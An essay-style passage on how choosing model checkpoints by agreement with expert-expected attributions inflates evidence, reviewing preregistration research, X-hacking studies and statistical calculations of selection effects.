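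A related error in neuroscience is circular analysis, or double dipping, in which researchers use the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization* credits Kriegeskorte and colleagues with describing the problem. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a treatment that has no overall effect on a group of neurons. The researchers split the neurons by how active they were before treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. But some neurons were quiet at first only by chance, and those would have become more active without treatment.

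Researchers can do this without noticing. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (2022) describes researchers alternating between preliminary graphs and tests for months, until they forget which came first. A team that looks at heat maps throughout a long project could easily lose track too.

The four practices have the same parts:

| | Optional stopping | Measuring a constant | Circular analysis | Attribution-guided selection |
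|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The treatment has an effect | The accepted value is right | A brain region responds to a task | Good predictions depend on the features experts named |
| What changes between looks | Number of participants | Corrections for error | Regions or time windows included | The model's parameters |
| Stopping or selection rule | Stop once p is below 0.05 | Stop once the result is near the accepted value | Keep the regions that respond | Keep the checkpoint that agrees |
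| Reported result | A significant effect | A confirmed value | A significant response | A model that relies on the expected features |

Selecting among checkpoints is worse than optional stopping in one respect. Someone who practises optional stopping collects new data between analyses, whereas a team that trains for another ten epochs on the same examples gets another model to examine but no new information about trees or immune cells.

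The usual remedy for circular analysis is to select on one set of data and test on another, but that solves only half of the problem here. Suppose a team picks a checkpoint by its agreement on validation images, and the score is still high on fresh test images. The team now has good evidence that this checkpoint's attributions match the expectation. But it picked the checkpoint for that match, so the result still does not show that good predictions depend on the tree. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023) similarly distinguishes circular analyses of noise from circular analyses of knowledge, in which researchers present what their field already knew as a new finding. New data can expose the first kind, but a finding that repeats existing knowledge will always hold up on new data.

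### Why agreement persuades

Selection would do less harm if people discounted the agreement it produces, but psychology research suggests that they tend to give it more weight. In belief bias, people judge an argument to be sound because they already believe its conclusion. The bias can affect even routine work. Jeng cites a review of 21 psychology studies in which observers recorded about 140,000 observations by hand. About two-thirds of their mistakes favoured their own hypothesis.

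Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, consider how such habits might affect people who interpret machine-learning models. One of their examples is an experiment by Peter Wason in which participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. The rule was simply that the numbers increase, but participants struggled to find it, apparently because they kept proposing sequences that fitted their first guess. Similarly, a team that stops at the first heat map highlighting the expected feature never looks for an equally accurate checkpoint that ignores that feature, which could prove the team wrong. Kliegr and colleagues note that their evidence comes from general psychology and that researchers still need to test it on machine-learning models.

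Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) ran such a test at a public employment agency in Europe, reported in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*. An algorithm rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. Counsellors could accept or change the rating, and then scored their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. At three of the six job centres, they also saw the six features with the most influence on the algorithm, according to SHAP. Counsellors became relatively more confident when the listed features included those they treated as strong causes of unemployment. Wan and colleagues call this extra confidence unwarranted, because the features explain the algorithm's output and need not be real causes of unemployment. With only six job centres, differences between the centres could account for some of the result, although Wan and colleagues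 think this unlikely.

If people trust explanations that match their beliefs, developers have a reason to produce such explanations. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses models in which one part highlights words in a text and a second part predicts from those words alone. Its example is a review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer is disappointed that the film is so short. If developers trained the first part to highlight what people would highlight, it could reach its decision from the word "Iran" but pass the word "disappointed" to the second part. Readers would find the highlight sensible and would not learn what had driven the decision. Choosing a checkpoint by its agreement with experts can favour one that happens to have the same fault, although the choice does not train the model to have it.

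### Where the comparison fails

The comparison with physics is imperfect because the electron has only one charge, while training can produce several good checkpoints. A physicist who stops too early publishes a wrong number, but a team that picks one of those checkpoints may still describe it accurately.

A team that wants a model only for predictions, like the hydrologist's colleagues who have to issue a forecast, has no hypothesis to confirm, so the critics' argument does not apply to it. The argument applies again if the team shows the model's attributions to the river authority as proof that gauge A matters. The business papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed suggest that people easily go from using a model for prediction to using it as evidence.

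Selection also doesn't mislead anyone who knows about it. Simmons and colleagues want researchers to disclose flexible analysis rather than stop using it. If a team reports that it saved 50 checkpoints and kept the one with the best agreement score, readers can discount that score. To know by how much, they also need the other 49 scores. The choice made little difference if all 50 scored between 0.85 and 0.90, but it accounts for most of the result if they ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Simmons and colleagues admit that their disclosure rules cannot reveal studies that researchers never report, and a team can likewise leave out training runs it abandoned.

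## The view that expectations must be declared before training

A third position is that a team should write down its expectation and its selection rule before training starts, so that readers don't have to rely on the team to remember and admit afterwards everything it tried. People who take this position accept the defenders' view that expert knowledge can help to choose a model. They also accept the critics' view that a match with expectations means little when nobody can tell how hard the team looked for it. If the team has published its rule in advance, readers at least know what kind of search produced the result.

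In *X-Hacking*, which named that practice, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) come close to this position. They think registering plans in advance could help, provided the plans cover all the models and settings a search could reach.

### Preregistration and registered reports

A preregistration is a dated plan that researchers write before they collect or analyse their data and cannot edit afterwards. It usually states the hypothesis, the measurements, the rules for excluding data and the statistical tests. Researchers file it with a registry, which may let them keep it private until they publish, and readers can then compare the plan with the paper. Medicine adopted the idea first. The American registry of clinical trials opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026).

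A registered report adds peer review of the plan. Pick, Takola and colleagues describe the two stages in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*. Researchers first send a journal their introduction and methods. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers carry out the study as planned. Reviewers check this when the finished paper arrives. Researchers have less reason to avoid a disappointing result, because it no longer prevents publication.

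### Whether declaring a plan changes the results

The evidence is stronger for registered reports than for preregistration alone. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. They think less selective publishing and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the difference. But researchers choose the format themselves and may prefer it for ideas they doubt, which would also lower the share of positive results.

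Parapsychology offers an unusual check on preregistration, because most scientists think there is no effect to find. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) reports that 16 per cent of results were significant in studies on an early parapsychology registry, against 46.6 per cent in unregistered studies from the same period. If psychic abilities don't exist, about 5 per cent of properly conducted tests should reach the usual threshold by chance, so the registered studies came much closer to the expected rate but still exceeded it.

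*Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. It found no evidence that preregistration by itself reduced p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result is significant. Many registrations had no analysis plan, or one too vague to restrict what the researchers did later. When researchers had also filed an analysis plan, the results were consistent with less p-hacking and less selective publishing.

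van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others. They found no clear difference in statistical significance or in the size of the reported effects. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with an average of about 960 participants against 537.

Many researchers also depart from their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis, led by the psychologist Peter Clayson, of brain-recording studies. Of 92 published studies with a registered plan, only 15 followed it completely. On average, the papers matched 60 per cent of the registered details. Clayson blames lack of time more than dishonesty. PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* recounts a similar check of 27 early preregistered psychology studies, in which only three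 either followed their plans exactly or reported every deviation.

None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to preregister, so careful researchers may be more willing to do it. Still, the economics results suggest that a plan's detail matters more than its existence. A team that registers only "the model should look at the tree" keeps nearly all the freedom it had before.

### Experience in machine learning

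Publication venues in AI do not require preregistration, as *Reproducibility* (2025) notes while arguing that they should. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS held workshops in 2020 and 2021 that reviewed papers before the experiments took place. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose something lighter that needs no reviewers. Their form has two phases:

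- Before any training, researchers record the research question, the outcome and inputs, the division of the data, the measures of success and the simpler methods they will use for comparison.
- After training and validation, but before testing, they record the final method, its settings and random seeds, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes to the first part.

The first phase matters because researchers can change the question as easily as they can change the model. Hofman and colleagues give an example from their earlier work on predicting how often people would share a social media post. They could predict whether a post would get at least ten shares with close to 100 per cent accuracy, largely because few posts were shared that often. When they predicted the number of shares instead, they could explain only about 35 per cent of the variation. A researcher who tried both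 could publish only the first result.

Six doctoral students used the form to plan a model that would predict depression from a survey of American teenagers. Several needed reminders to commit to one option. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values but kept to the registered one. But when the researchers asked what they would do if the test accuracy was disappointing, three of the six described steps that involved going back to the test data. Filling in the form made the students think about their choices, but not all of them learned from it why the test set should be used only once.

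The form would also allow a team to look through 50 sets of heat maps, choose the one it liked and still answer every question truthfully, because researchers complete the second phase after validation. For attribution-guided selection, the rule for choosing the checkpoint should be stated in the first phase.

Large language models raise a different difficulty, because researchers can try any number of prompts on a released model before they register a plan. Vaccaro used 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis to test whether such models exhibit anchoring, a human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the combination.

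Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the analysis and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, which the researchers presumed were all written by humans. When a combination of prompt and settings produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next in about 73 per cent of cases. In a preregistered test on a new model, six of seven such combinations produced no false finding.

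A team that trains its own model can do something similar by registering its rule and then starting new runs with new random seeds. The protection is probably weaker, because two runs of the same network on the same data are likely to have more in common than models from different companies.

*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) shows why new runs are still worthwhile. It reports three preregistered studies of what small neural networks represent about swirling fluids. For the second and third studies, Modgil published a hash of every checkpoint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The software also opened the test data only if the registered plan was in place and unmodified. The registered hypothesis failed in the first study, and the other two were only partly supported.

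In the second study, Modgil predicted that a particular training penalty would lower a measure of how prominent swirling was in the network by at least 0.20. On the same test data, the measure fell by 0.26 in networks from the exploratory stage but by 0.15 in newly trained ones, so the prediction would have passed if Modgil had kept the exploratory networks. The whole project took about 70 hours of computing on one consumer graphics card, so this kind of check is practical for small models.

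### A protocol for choosing checkpoints

Attribution-guided selection seems to have no published template, but the forms above can supply most of the parts. The table shows a possible plan for the kahikatea photographs, with invented figures.

| Item | What the team declares before training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected features | What a good model should rely on, and who says so | The pixels that two botanists marked as kahikatea before seeing any heat maps |
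| Attribution method | The method, software version and settings | One named gradient method, applied at one named layer |
| Agreement score | The formula and the value that counts as agreement | The chance that a tree pixel scores higher than a non-tree pixel, averaged over the images; at least 0.75 |
| Accuracy threshold | How much accuracy the team will give up | At most one percentage point below the best validation accuracy in any run |
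| Runs and checkpoints | How many candidates there will be | Five new runs with listed seeds, each saved after every one of 50 epochs, giving 250 checkpoints |
| Stopping and selection rule | When training ends and which checkpoint wins | Finish every run, then keep the checkpoint with the highest agreement among those that meet the accuracy threshold |
| Separate data | Which examples serve which purpose | Different images for training, for choosing and for the final measurement |
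| Fallback | What happens if no checkpoint qualifies | Keep the most accurate checkpoint and report that none agreed |

Thomas and colleagues say the plan should be worded so that an outsider can decide from it alone whether a new model qualifies. A plan for choosing checkpoints should therefore also cover awkward cases, such as a run that crashes at epoch 30 or two checkpoints with the same score. Vaccaro would have researchers give the exact version of the model and disclose their pilot work. A team choosing checkpoints should likewise say how many runs it has already trained and which attribution methods it has tried, since it may have settled on its method because the pilot heat maps looked right.

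If the team cannot finish every run, it can register an early-stopping rule instead. The rule should specify the epoch at which the team will first compute agreement, how often it will do so after that, and how many checks without improvement will end the run. The team should also keep every checkpoint saved up to that point.

The team needs expert markings on both the images it uses to choose a checkpoint and those it uses for the final measurement, and the plan should name the score on the second set as the one to report. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of how language models gain and lose rules during training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counts an unscoreable prediction as a pass. A team could also mark a prediction unscoreable if its attribution method fails a faithfulness check.

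Agreement found by searching a whole training run is weak evidence that the experts are right, even if the team follows its plan perfectly, so the critics' main point still holds. Registering the search only prevents the team from weakening that evidence further by searching more without disclosing it.

The team can register a second measurement, the agreement score of the checkpoint that accuracy alone would have chosen. Nobody picked that checkpoint for its agreement, so its score is better evidence of whether good predictors tend to rely on the tree. The measurement requires no extra training, and the team can still use the checkpoint selected for agreement to make its forecasts.

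### Three further safeguards

#### Explanation histograms

Sharma and colleagues propose a check for reviewers who suspect an author searched for a convenient explanation. The reviewer trains many reasonable models on the same data, computes the reported explanation for each and plots the results as a histogram. If the published value lies far into a tail, the author may have selected it.

Their example concerns height in a heart disease dataset, where they measured whether SHAP gave taller people a higher or lower predicted risk. Some models more accurate than the baseline gave a negative relationship, while others gave a positive one or none. An author could have published any of these as the finding. DFKI's *ICML 2025* (2025), a statement from the German research centre where the work took place, recommends routinely showing such histograms and disclosing the full range of models the search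 covered.

For checkpoints, the histogram would show the agreement score of every checkpoint that meets the accuracy threshold, with the chosen one marked. The chosen checkpoint will be at or near the top by design, so its position is not suspicious, and the other scores are more informative. If only three of the others are above 0.75, models can evidently be accurate without relying on the expected features.

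Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the team should plot each run separately. Otherwise 40 neighbouring checkpoints could look like 40 independent confirmations. Sharma and colleagues also warn that the models a search covers may not represent all reasonable models, and five runs of one network certainly don't.

#### Blinded rating

Experts sometimes judge heat maps by eye because marking every pixel would take too long. They may then rate a checkpoint more generously if they know the team prefers it. To prevent this, the team can hide each checkpoint's identity, epoch and accuracy from the experts and show the maps in random order, much as physicists hide a result until they have finished the analysis.

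*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) provides a precedent for blinded rating. In that study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision viewed 60 pairs of images and heat maps from three models, in random order and without the models' names. They rated whether each map explained the decision sufficiently and whether it made them trust the classification. Applying this established method to attribution-guided selection is a new suggestion, since the students did not compare maps with an expert expectation or choose among checkpoints.

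It would help to mix in some maps from an untrained network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) found that some widely used methods produce maps that do not depend on what the model has learned. If raters like the untrained network's maps just as much, their ratings are not evidence about training. Even blinded raters may prefer any map that highlights a tree, whether or not it is faithful. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), which proposes guidelines for research on the inner workings of models, advises against relying mainly on subjective human scores and recommends automated, preregistered tests. Where marked pixels are available, the team should use them.

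#### Decoy expectations

A decoy expectation is a deliberately wrong one that resembles the real one in other respects. The team repeats its whole selection procedure with the decoy and records how much agreement it finds. This too is a suggestion without a direct published source. The test takes little extra work because the team has already trained the checkpoints and computed their attributions.

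For the kahikatea photographs, the team could swap the outlines of the trees between images. The swapped outlines would have realistic shapes and sizes but would usually be in the wrong place. Suppose the best agreement score is 0.84 with the real outlines. If it is 0.80 with the swapped outlines, the real score is unimpressive. Perhaps the trees usually stand near the middle of the picture, and some checkpoint was bound to highlight the middle. If the best score with the swapped outlines is 0.58, neither the search across checkpoints nor the composition of the photographs can explain much of the 0.84.

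One decoy could give an unusual result by chance, so the team should generate many by a registered method. With 99 decoys, a real expectation no better than the decoys would have a one in 100 chance of ranking first, ignoring ties. This calculation requires decoys comparable to the real expectation. Outlines placed in the corners of every image would be too easy to beat. With tabular data, a random set of features might score well because it includes close substitutes for the real ones.

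The nearest precedent comes from networks whose designers build biological knowledge into the connections. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) took several published networks of this kind and replaced the known biological links with random ones, keeping the number of connections similar. Over 20 runs of each version, the random networks did as well as the originals or better. Modgil's fluid study included a comparable control. One network learned to predict real fluid motion, and another learned to predict invented motion that broke the physical laws in question. Three properties of real flows were slightly easier to read from the second network, although the invented motion was also easier to predict. Without this comparison, the first network's advantage over an untrained one could have been mistaken for knowledge of physics.

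### Objections to declaring everything first

Preregistration allows exploratory work, although some researchers object that they cannot plan such work in advance. A team may not know which attribution method suits its network until it has tried several, and its experts may notice something important only when they see the heat maps. Modgil labelled every result as confirmatory, exploratory or chosen after the fact, and Hofman and colleagues allow researchers to change their plans if they report the changes. A team can also explore with pilot runs, write down what it has learned and then test it on new runs.

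This answer works less well when a training run costs millions and the team can afford only one. Such a team can still register a rule before the run starts, but it will have to guess some of the details. It should expect to report deviations from the rule, and readers should give its result less weight than a result from new runs.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) argues that preregistration is less urgent in fields where replication is already easy and false positives are less of a risk. Language-processing researchers, for example, often share their code and data. Releasing all of a team's checkpoints may be more useful than declaring expectations in advance, because anyone can then compute the agreement scores that the team did not report. However, outsiders will still not see the runs that the team abandoned.

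Planning can also make researchers too narrow. PLOS Blogs reports that the psychologist E. J. Wagenmakers calls this "model myopia", in which a researcher tests and reports only one statistical model. A team that registers one selection rule and publishes one checkpoint has the same problem, even if it follows the plan exactly, which is a good reason to include the histogram in the plan from the start.

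Much evidence from economics and psychology supports the objection that people write vague plans or ignore them. Software can enforce some of the rules, as it did for Modgil, but the team has to make sure that it runs. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a script that should have checked each change to the project against the registered plan. Its authors report that they later discovered they had never connected the script to the project, and that they found no evidence that it had ever run.

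Software also cannot detect runs that a team trained on another machine before it registered its expectation. Mariusz Maziarz, in a paper for the 2026 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, calls the general problem "pre-hacking", in which researchers try several analyses and then preregister the one that gives the result they want. New seeds offer limited protection, because a team that has seen the tree highlighted in ten pilot runs can be fairly confident of seeing it highlighted in the eleventh. Disclosing the pilot runs helps if the team is honest. Readers can also check whether the experts had published their expectation before the project began.

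Finally, an expectation can be false even if it was registered before training. Two hydrologists who follow the same plan but register different gauges, A and B, will end up with different river models, 10 + 3A and 10 + 3B. The date on each plan shows only that its author did not invent the expectation after seeing the model.

A plan can expose a false belief only if it includes a result that would count against that belief. Modgil's first study had such a condition, and the hypothesis failed. A team choosing checkpoints could declare that it will doubt the experts if the most accurate checkpoint in four of its five runs scores below 0.75, or if checkpoints that agree with the experts do worse on photographs from a new forest. Without such a condition, the team could follow every step of the protocol, keep a model that relies on the wrong feature and never find out.

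## How much agreement selection creates by itself

Readers who know how many checkpoints a team searched can estimate how much weight to give a match with the experts. The critics' example assumed a success rate for the search, but this rate can be calculated if the checkpoints are independent.

### One match found in a search

Suppose a checkpoint matches the experts' expectation with probability 0.6 if their belief about the world is true and 0.1 if it is false (these figures are invented). A team chooses one checkpoint before training, say the one at epoch 50, and it matches. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6, so a reader who started with even odds should now think the belief is 86 per cent likely to be true.

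Another team searches K checkpoints and reports only that it found a match. Its search fails only if every checkpoint fails to match. If the checkpoints are independent, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − 0.4^K) / (1 − 0.9^K)

| Checkpoints searched | Chance of a match if the belief is true | Chance of a match if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a match, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
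| 1, named in advance | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% | 2.4 | 71% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 88% | 1.14 | 53% |

With 50 checkpoints, the number in each kahikatea run, the ratio is about 1.005, so the match provides almost no evidence. A reader who doesn't know that the team searched 20 checkpoints will put the belief at 86 per cent instead of 53.

### Reporting the count

The team can restore the evidence by reporting how many checkpoints matched. Each match multiplies the odds by 6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or 4/9. For n matches among K checkpoints, the likelihood ratio is therefore

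6^n × (4/9)^(K − n)

The team should expect about 12 matches in 20 if the belief is true and about two if it is false. Two matches favour its being false by about 61,000 to 1, while 12 favour its being true by about 3.3 million to 1. The evidence supports the belief only if there are at least seven matches. A team that found two matches and showed readers only the better one would present strong evidence against the belief as support for it.

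The same calculation works for a team that inspects checkpoints in turn and stops at the first match. If the first checkpoint matches, the ratio is 6. It falls to 2.7 if the first match is the second checkpoint, 1.2 if it is the third, and 0.53 if it is the fourth, which is slight evidence against the belief. Stopping at a match does no harm here as long as the team reports the earlier failures and decided what counts as a match before seeing the maps. Choosing the definition afterwards would bring back the problem of forking paths.

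These very large ratios depend on the checkpoints being independent, and checkpoints from one run are not. In the extreme case, all 20 match or fail together, so 20 matches give no more evidence than one, and the ratio is 6. Searching also does no harm then, because the team has in effect had only one chance to find agreement.

Separate runs are closer to being independent. If three out of five independent runs matched, the ratio would be about 43. But runs on the same data share whatever is unusual about those data. If the rainfall records favour gauge A, every run will tend to rely on gauge A, whether or not it is the better guide to the river. The count then measures how reliably training on these records produces agreement, and the team needs other records to learn much more about the river.

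### The gain from taking the best score

Most agreement scores are numbers, so a team usually keeps the highest one instead of looking for a yes or no. The expected benefit has a simple formula. Suppose that the scores of K checkpoints all have the same average and the same standard deviation σ, and that any two of them have correlation ρ. Each score then has two parts. One part is common to all the checkpoints and accounts for a share ρ of the variance. Picking the highest score gains nothing from this part, since every candidate has it. The other part is particular to the checkpoint and has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best one exceeds the average by an expected

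gain = σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(K)

where m(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For K = 50 it is 2.25. The table gives the gain in standard deviations.

| Candidates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

If the checkpoints' agreement scores have a correlation of 0.9, picking the best of 50 raises agreement by 0.71 standard deviations on average. Picking the better of two independent models would raise it by 0.56, and picking the best of three would raise it by 0.85. So selecting among 50 closely related checkpoints raises agreement about as much as selecting among two or three unrelated models. Selecting among five separate runs with one checkpoint each would raise it more than selecting among the 50 checkpoints, even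 if the runs had a correlation of 0.5.

Suppose the average agreement score is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Taking the best of 50 independent models would raise the expected score to 0.81, and taking the best of 50 checkpoints whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 would raise it to about 0.74. If the team had declared 0.75 as the threshold for agreement, the best independent model would typically pass and the best correlated checkpoint would typically fall just short.

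The standard deviation of the scores within a single run estimates σ√(1 − ρ), even though one run isn't enough to estimate σ and ρ separately. A reader who has all 50 scores can therefore multiply their standard deviation by 2.25 to see roughly how much agreement selection added.

This shortcut assumes that the scores have no trend. If agreement rises steadily during training, the last checkpoint may score highest because the model has changed, and the formula would wrongly treat that as chance. Neighbouring epochs also resemble each other more than distant ones, so a single value of ρ is a simplification.

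### One run or several

Checkpoints from one run share the same starting weights, and each is the previous checkpoint plus some small updates. There is indirect evidence that this limits how much their attributions differ. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets. In each pool they varied the starting weights, the order of the training examples, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training), or all three. They then took pairs of networks that performed about equally well and gave the same answer for an input, and measured how many of the highest-ranked features the two shared.

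Networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest top features. Those that began from the same weights and differed only in data order or dropout shared more, although the difference was smaller on images. Varying everything gave similar results to varying the starting weights alone. Checkpoints from one run have even more in common, so they probably share even more top features. This is an inference, because Apicella and colleagues compared only finished networks.

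They also found that having many good models does not guarantee a wide choice of explanations. On the tabular data, changing the order of the examples usually left more networks within the accuracy margin than changing the starting weights did, but those networks' attributions were more alike. A team with 40 accurate checkpoints may therefore have far fewer than 40 distinct explanations to choose from.

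Attributions can still change a lot during training. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) follows the language model Olmo-3-7B-Think through the stages after its initial training. The researchers took prompts on which an early checkpoint had failed and measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output at later checkpoints. The attributions changed most during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and less during the final stage of reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for answers that a program can check. A team that searches across several stages therefore has a wider range of attributions to select from than one that searches only the last stage.

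A team can measure how much selection alone increases agreement for its own model. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) describes computing attributions after every epoch on the same small set of held-out examples, so that any change comes from the model. If the attributions hardly change over the last 20 epochs, choosing among those epochs cannot add much agreement.

### How much attributions vary between seeds

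Training the same network again with a new random seed can change its attributions considerably, but how much depends on the measure used. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed used a strict test in *Agree to Disagree*. They trained one type of network several times to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid, in chest X-rays. For each pair of networks, they fitted a simple classifier to predict, from the SHAP values alone, which network had produced them. The pair's consistency is 1 if the classifier does no better than chance and 0 if it is always right.

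The X-ray networks had an average consistency of 0.33. For several types of network that recognise handwritten digits it was between 0 and 0.07, although all were at least 95 per cent accurate. Support vector machines, an older method with much less randomness in its training, reached 0.94. However, a consistency near zero means only that the classifier can tell the networks' explanations apart, which it can do from small differences if they are systematic. Two such networks may still both highlight the tree.

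Counting shared features measures agreement more directly. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2022), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, compared networks that predict credit risk from a German dataset. On average, networks with similar accuracy shared fewer than two of their five most important features. The dataset has only 800 examples, and the networks' accuracy varied more on it than on the other datasets in the study.

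Black and colleagues also proved that, in principle, there is almost no limit to how much the gradients of two models can differ when the models give the same answers. They start with any classifier that answers yes when its output is above zero and no when it is below, and an unrelated function that is continuous, bounded and smooth apart from some corners. They shift the function up until it is above zero wherever the classifier answers yes, and down until it is below zero wherever the classifier answers no. The shifted function then gives the same answers as the classifier. Adding a constant does not change a gradient, so except close to the boundary between yes and no, its gradients are still those of the unrelated function. The two models' gradient heat maps can therefore be completely different. In practice, the kind of model that training tends to produce limits these differences.

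Coarser descriptions of what a model uses are usually more stable across seeds. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) reports on networks that plan vehicle routes, each trained with four seeds. When two networks differed only in their seed, the most important location was the same about half the time. The most important family of features was the same between 63 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the design. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) likewise found that correlations between attributions, computed over regions of an image, stayed stable across seeds. Selection should therefore create less agreement when experts expect the model to use the whole tree than when they expect it to use particular branches. The broader expectation may also be easier to match by accident, which makes each match weaker evidence.

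*Is Attention Interpretation?* (Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez, 2022) is the study closest to attribution-guided selection, because it used artificial tasks in which the inputs that mattered were known. In each task, a network takes a bag of 250 items and answers a question about the whole bag, such as whether it contains a handwritten 3. The network gives each item an attention weight, which sets how much the item counts towards the answer. Haab et al. scored these weights by the chance that an item that matters gets a higher weight than one that doesn't, which has the same form as the kahikatea score. For each of nine tasks, they took the five configurations with the best validation accuracy and trained each with 100 seeds.

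Some configurations produced scores in a narrow range around 0.75. Others also produced a substantial share of networks that scored about 0.5, no better than chance. Haab and colleagues then looked only at the most accurate tenth of the networks from each configuration. In that group, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was as small as 0.06 for one configuration and as large as 0.83 for another trained on the same task. In seven of the nine tasks, validation accuracy had almost no correlation with the score. A team with an unstable configuration could retrain until the weights looked right and report a high score from a method that often produces a low one, and its accuracy figures would not show the problem.

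Choosing among types of model can give selection more scope to create agreement than choosing among seeds. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models' SHAP feature rankings on 24 tabular datasets, using only cases in which five models made the same prediction. The correlation between two models' rankings, which is 1 when they put the features in the same order, averaged 0.68 for pairs of tree-based models and 0.42 for a tree-based model paired with a logistic regression. In one dataset, XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income group for 200 people, but XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied mainly on education, sex and age. Experts who expected either set of features could have found a model that matched.

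Neural networks were an exception to the pattern. In a further comparison, the average correlation was 0.55 between two networks and 0.51 between a network and a tree-based model, so retraining a network changed the explanation almost as much as replacing it with a tree-based model. When Thackshanaramana retrained XGBoost on the same data with a new seed, the correlation was 1.00, probably because XGBoost by default uses every row and feature at each step, so changing the seed has no effect.

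### Measuring the winner again

Checkpoints differ in agreement partly because the images used to measure it happen to suit some checkpoints better than others. Suppose 50 checkpoints have an average score of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so the best one scores about 0.79. If half of the variance between checkpoints reflects real differences and half reflects luck with the images, that checkpoint should keep about half of its lead over the average on new images and score about 0.745. If all of the variance is luck, it should score about 0.70.

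Measuring agreement again on separate images, as the protocol requires, removes this luck from the reported score, but it cannot show whether a new run would produce a checkpoint like the selected one. To learn what training usually produces, the team has to train again and measure agreement without using it to select a checkpoint.

### Searching for an explanation on purpose

The calculations so far assume that the team takes the best of the candidates it has. Someone who wants a particular explanation can also look for new candidates that provide it. Sharma and colleagues tested how easy such X-hacking is on 23 public tabular datasets with two possible outcomes. For each dataset, they trained a random forest with default settings as a baseline and used SHAP to find its most important feature. They then tried to make that feature look unimportant without losing accuracy.

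#### Cherry-picking

Their first method used auto-sklearn, a program that tries different ways of preparing the data, types of model and settings. They ran it for an hour on each dataset, optimizing only for accuracy, then searched the resulting models for any that were more accurate than the baseline and in which the chosen feature was no longer among the top three.

For about a third of the datasets, they found no such model. For a similar share, almost every model that beat the baseline had dropped the feature from its top three, so an honest analyst would probably also have reported a different top feature from the baseline's. Success also depended on which part of the explanation they wanted to change. In the heart disease data, the importance of the top three features stayed close to the baseline, but the effect of height varied between models.

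#### Directed search

The second method searched for models that had both high accuracy and the desired explanation, a low average SHAP value for a chosen feature. Sharma and colleagues ran this search for up to 12 hours for each of 92 features, the four most important from each baseline. They compared random search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Bayesian optimisation did better for most features, and on average it reached random search's best result three hours sooner. Random search did better for the rest, reaching Bayesian optimisation's best result about 55 minutes sooner.

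For 20 of the 92 features, neither method found a defensible model, which Sharma and colleagues interpret as a sign that these features resist X-hacking. But they define a defensible model as one that performs at least as well as the baseline, a random forest. The searches may have failed because that baseline was hard to match, rather than because the features were hard to hide.

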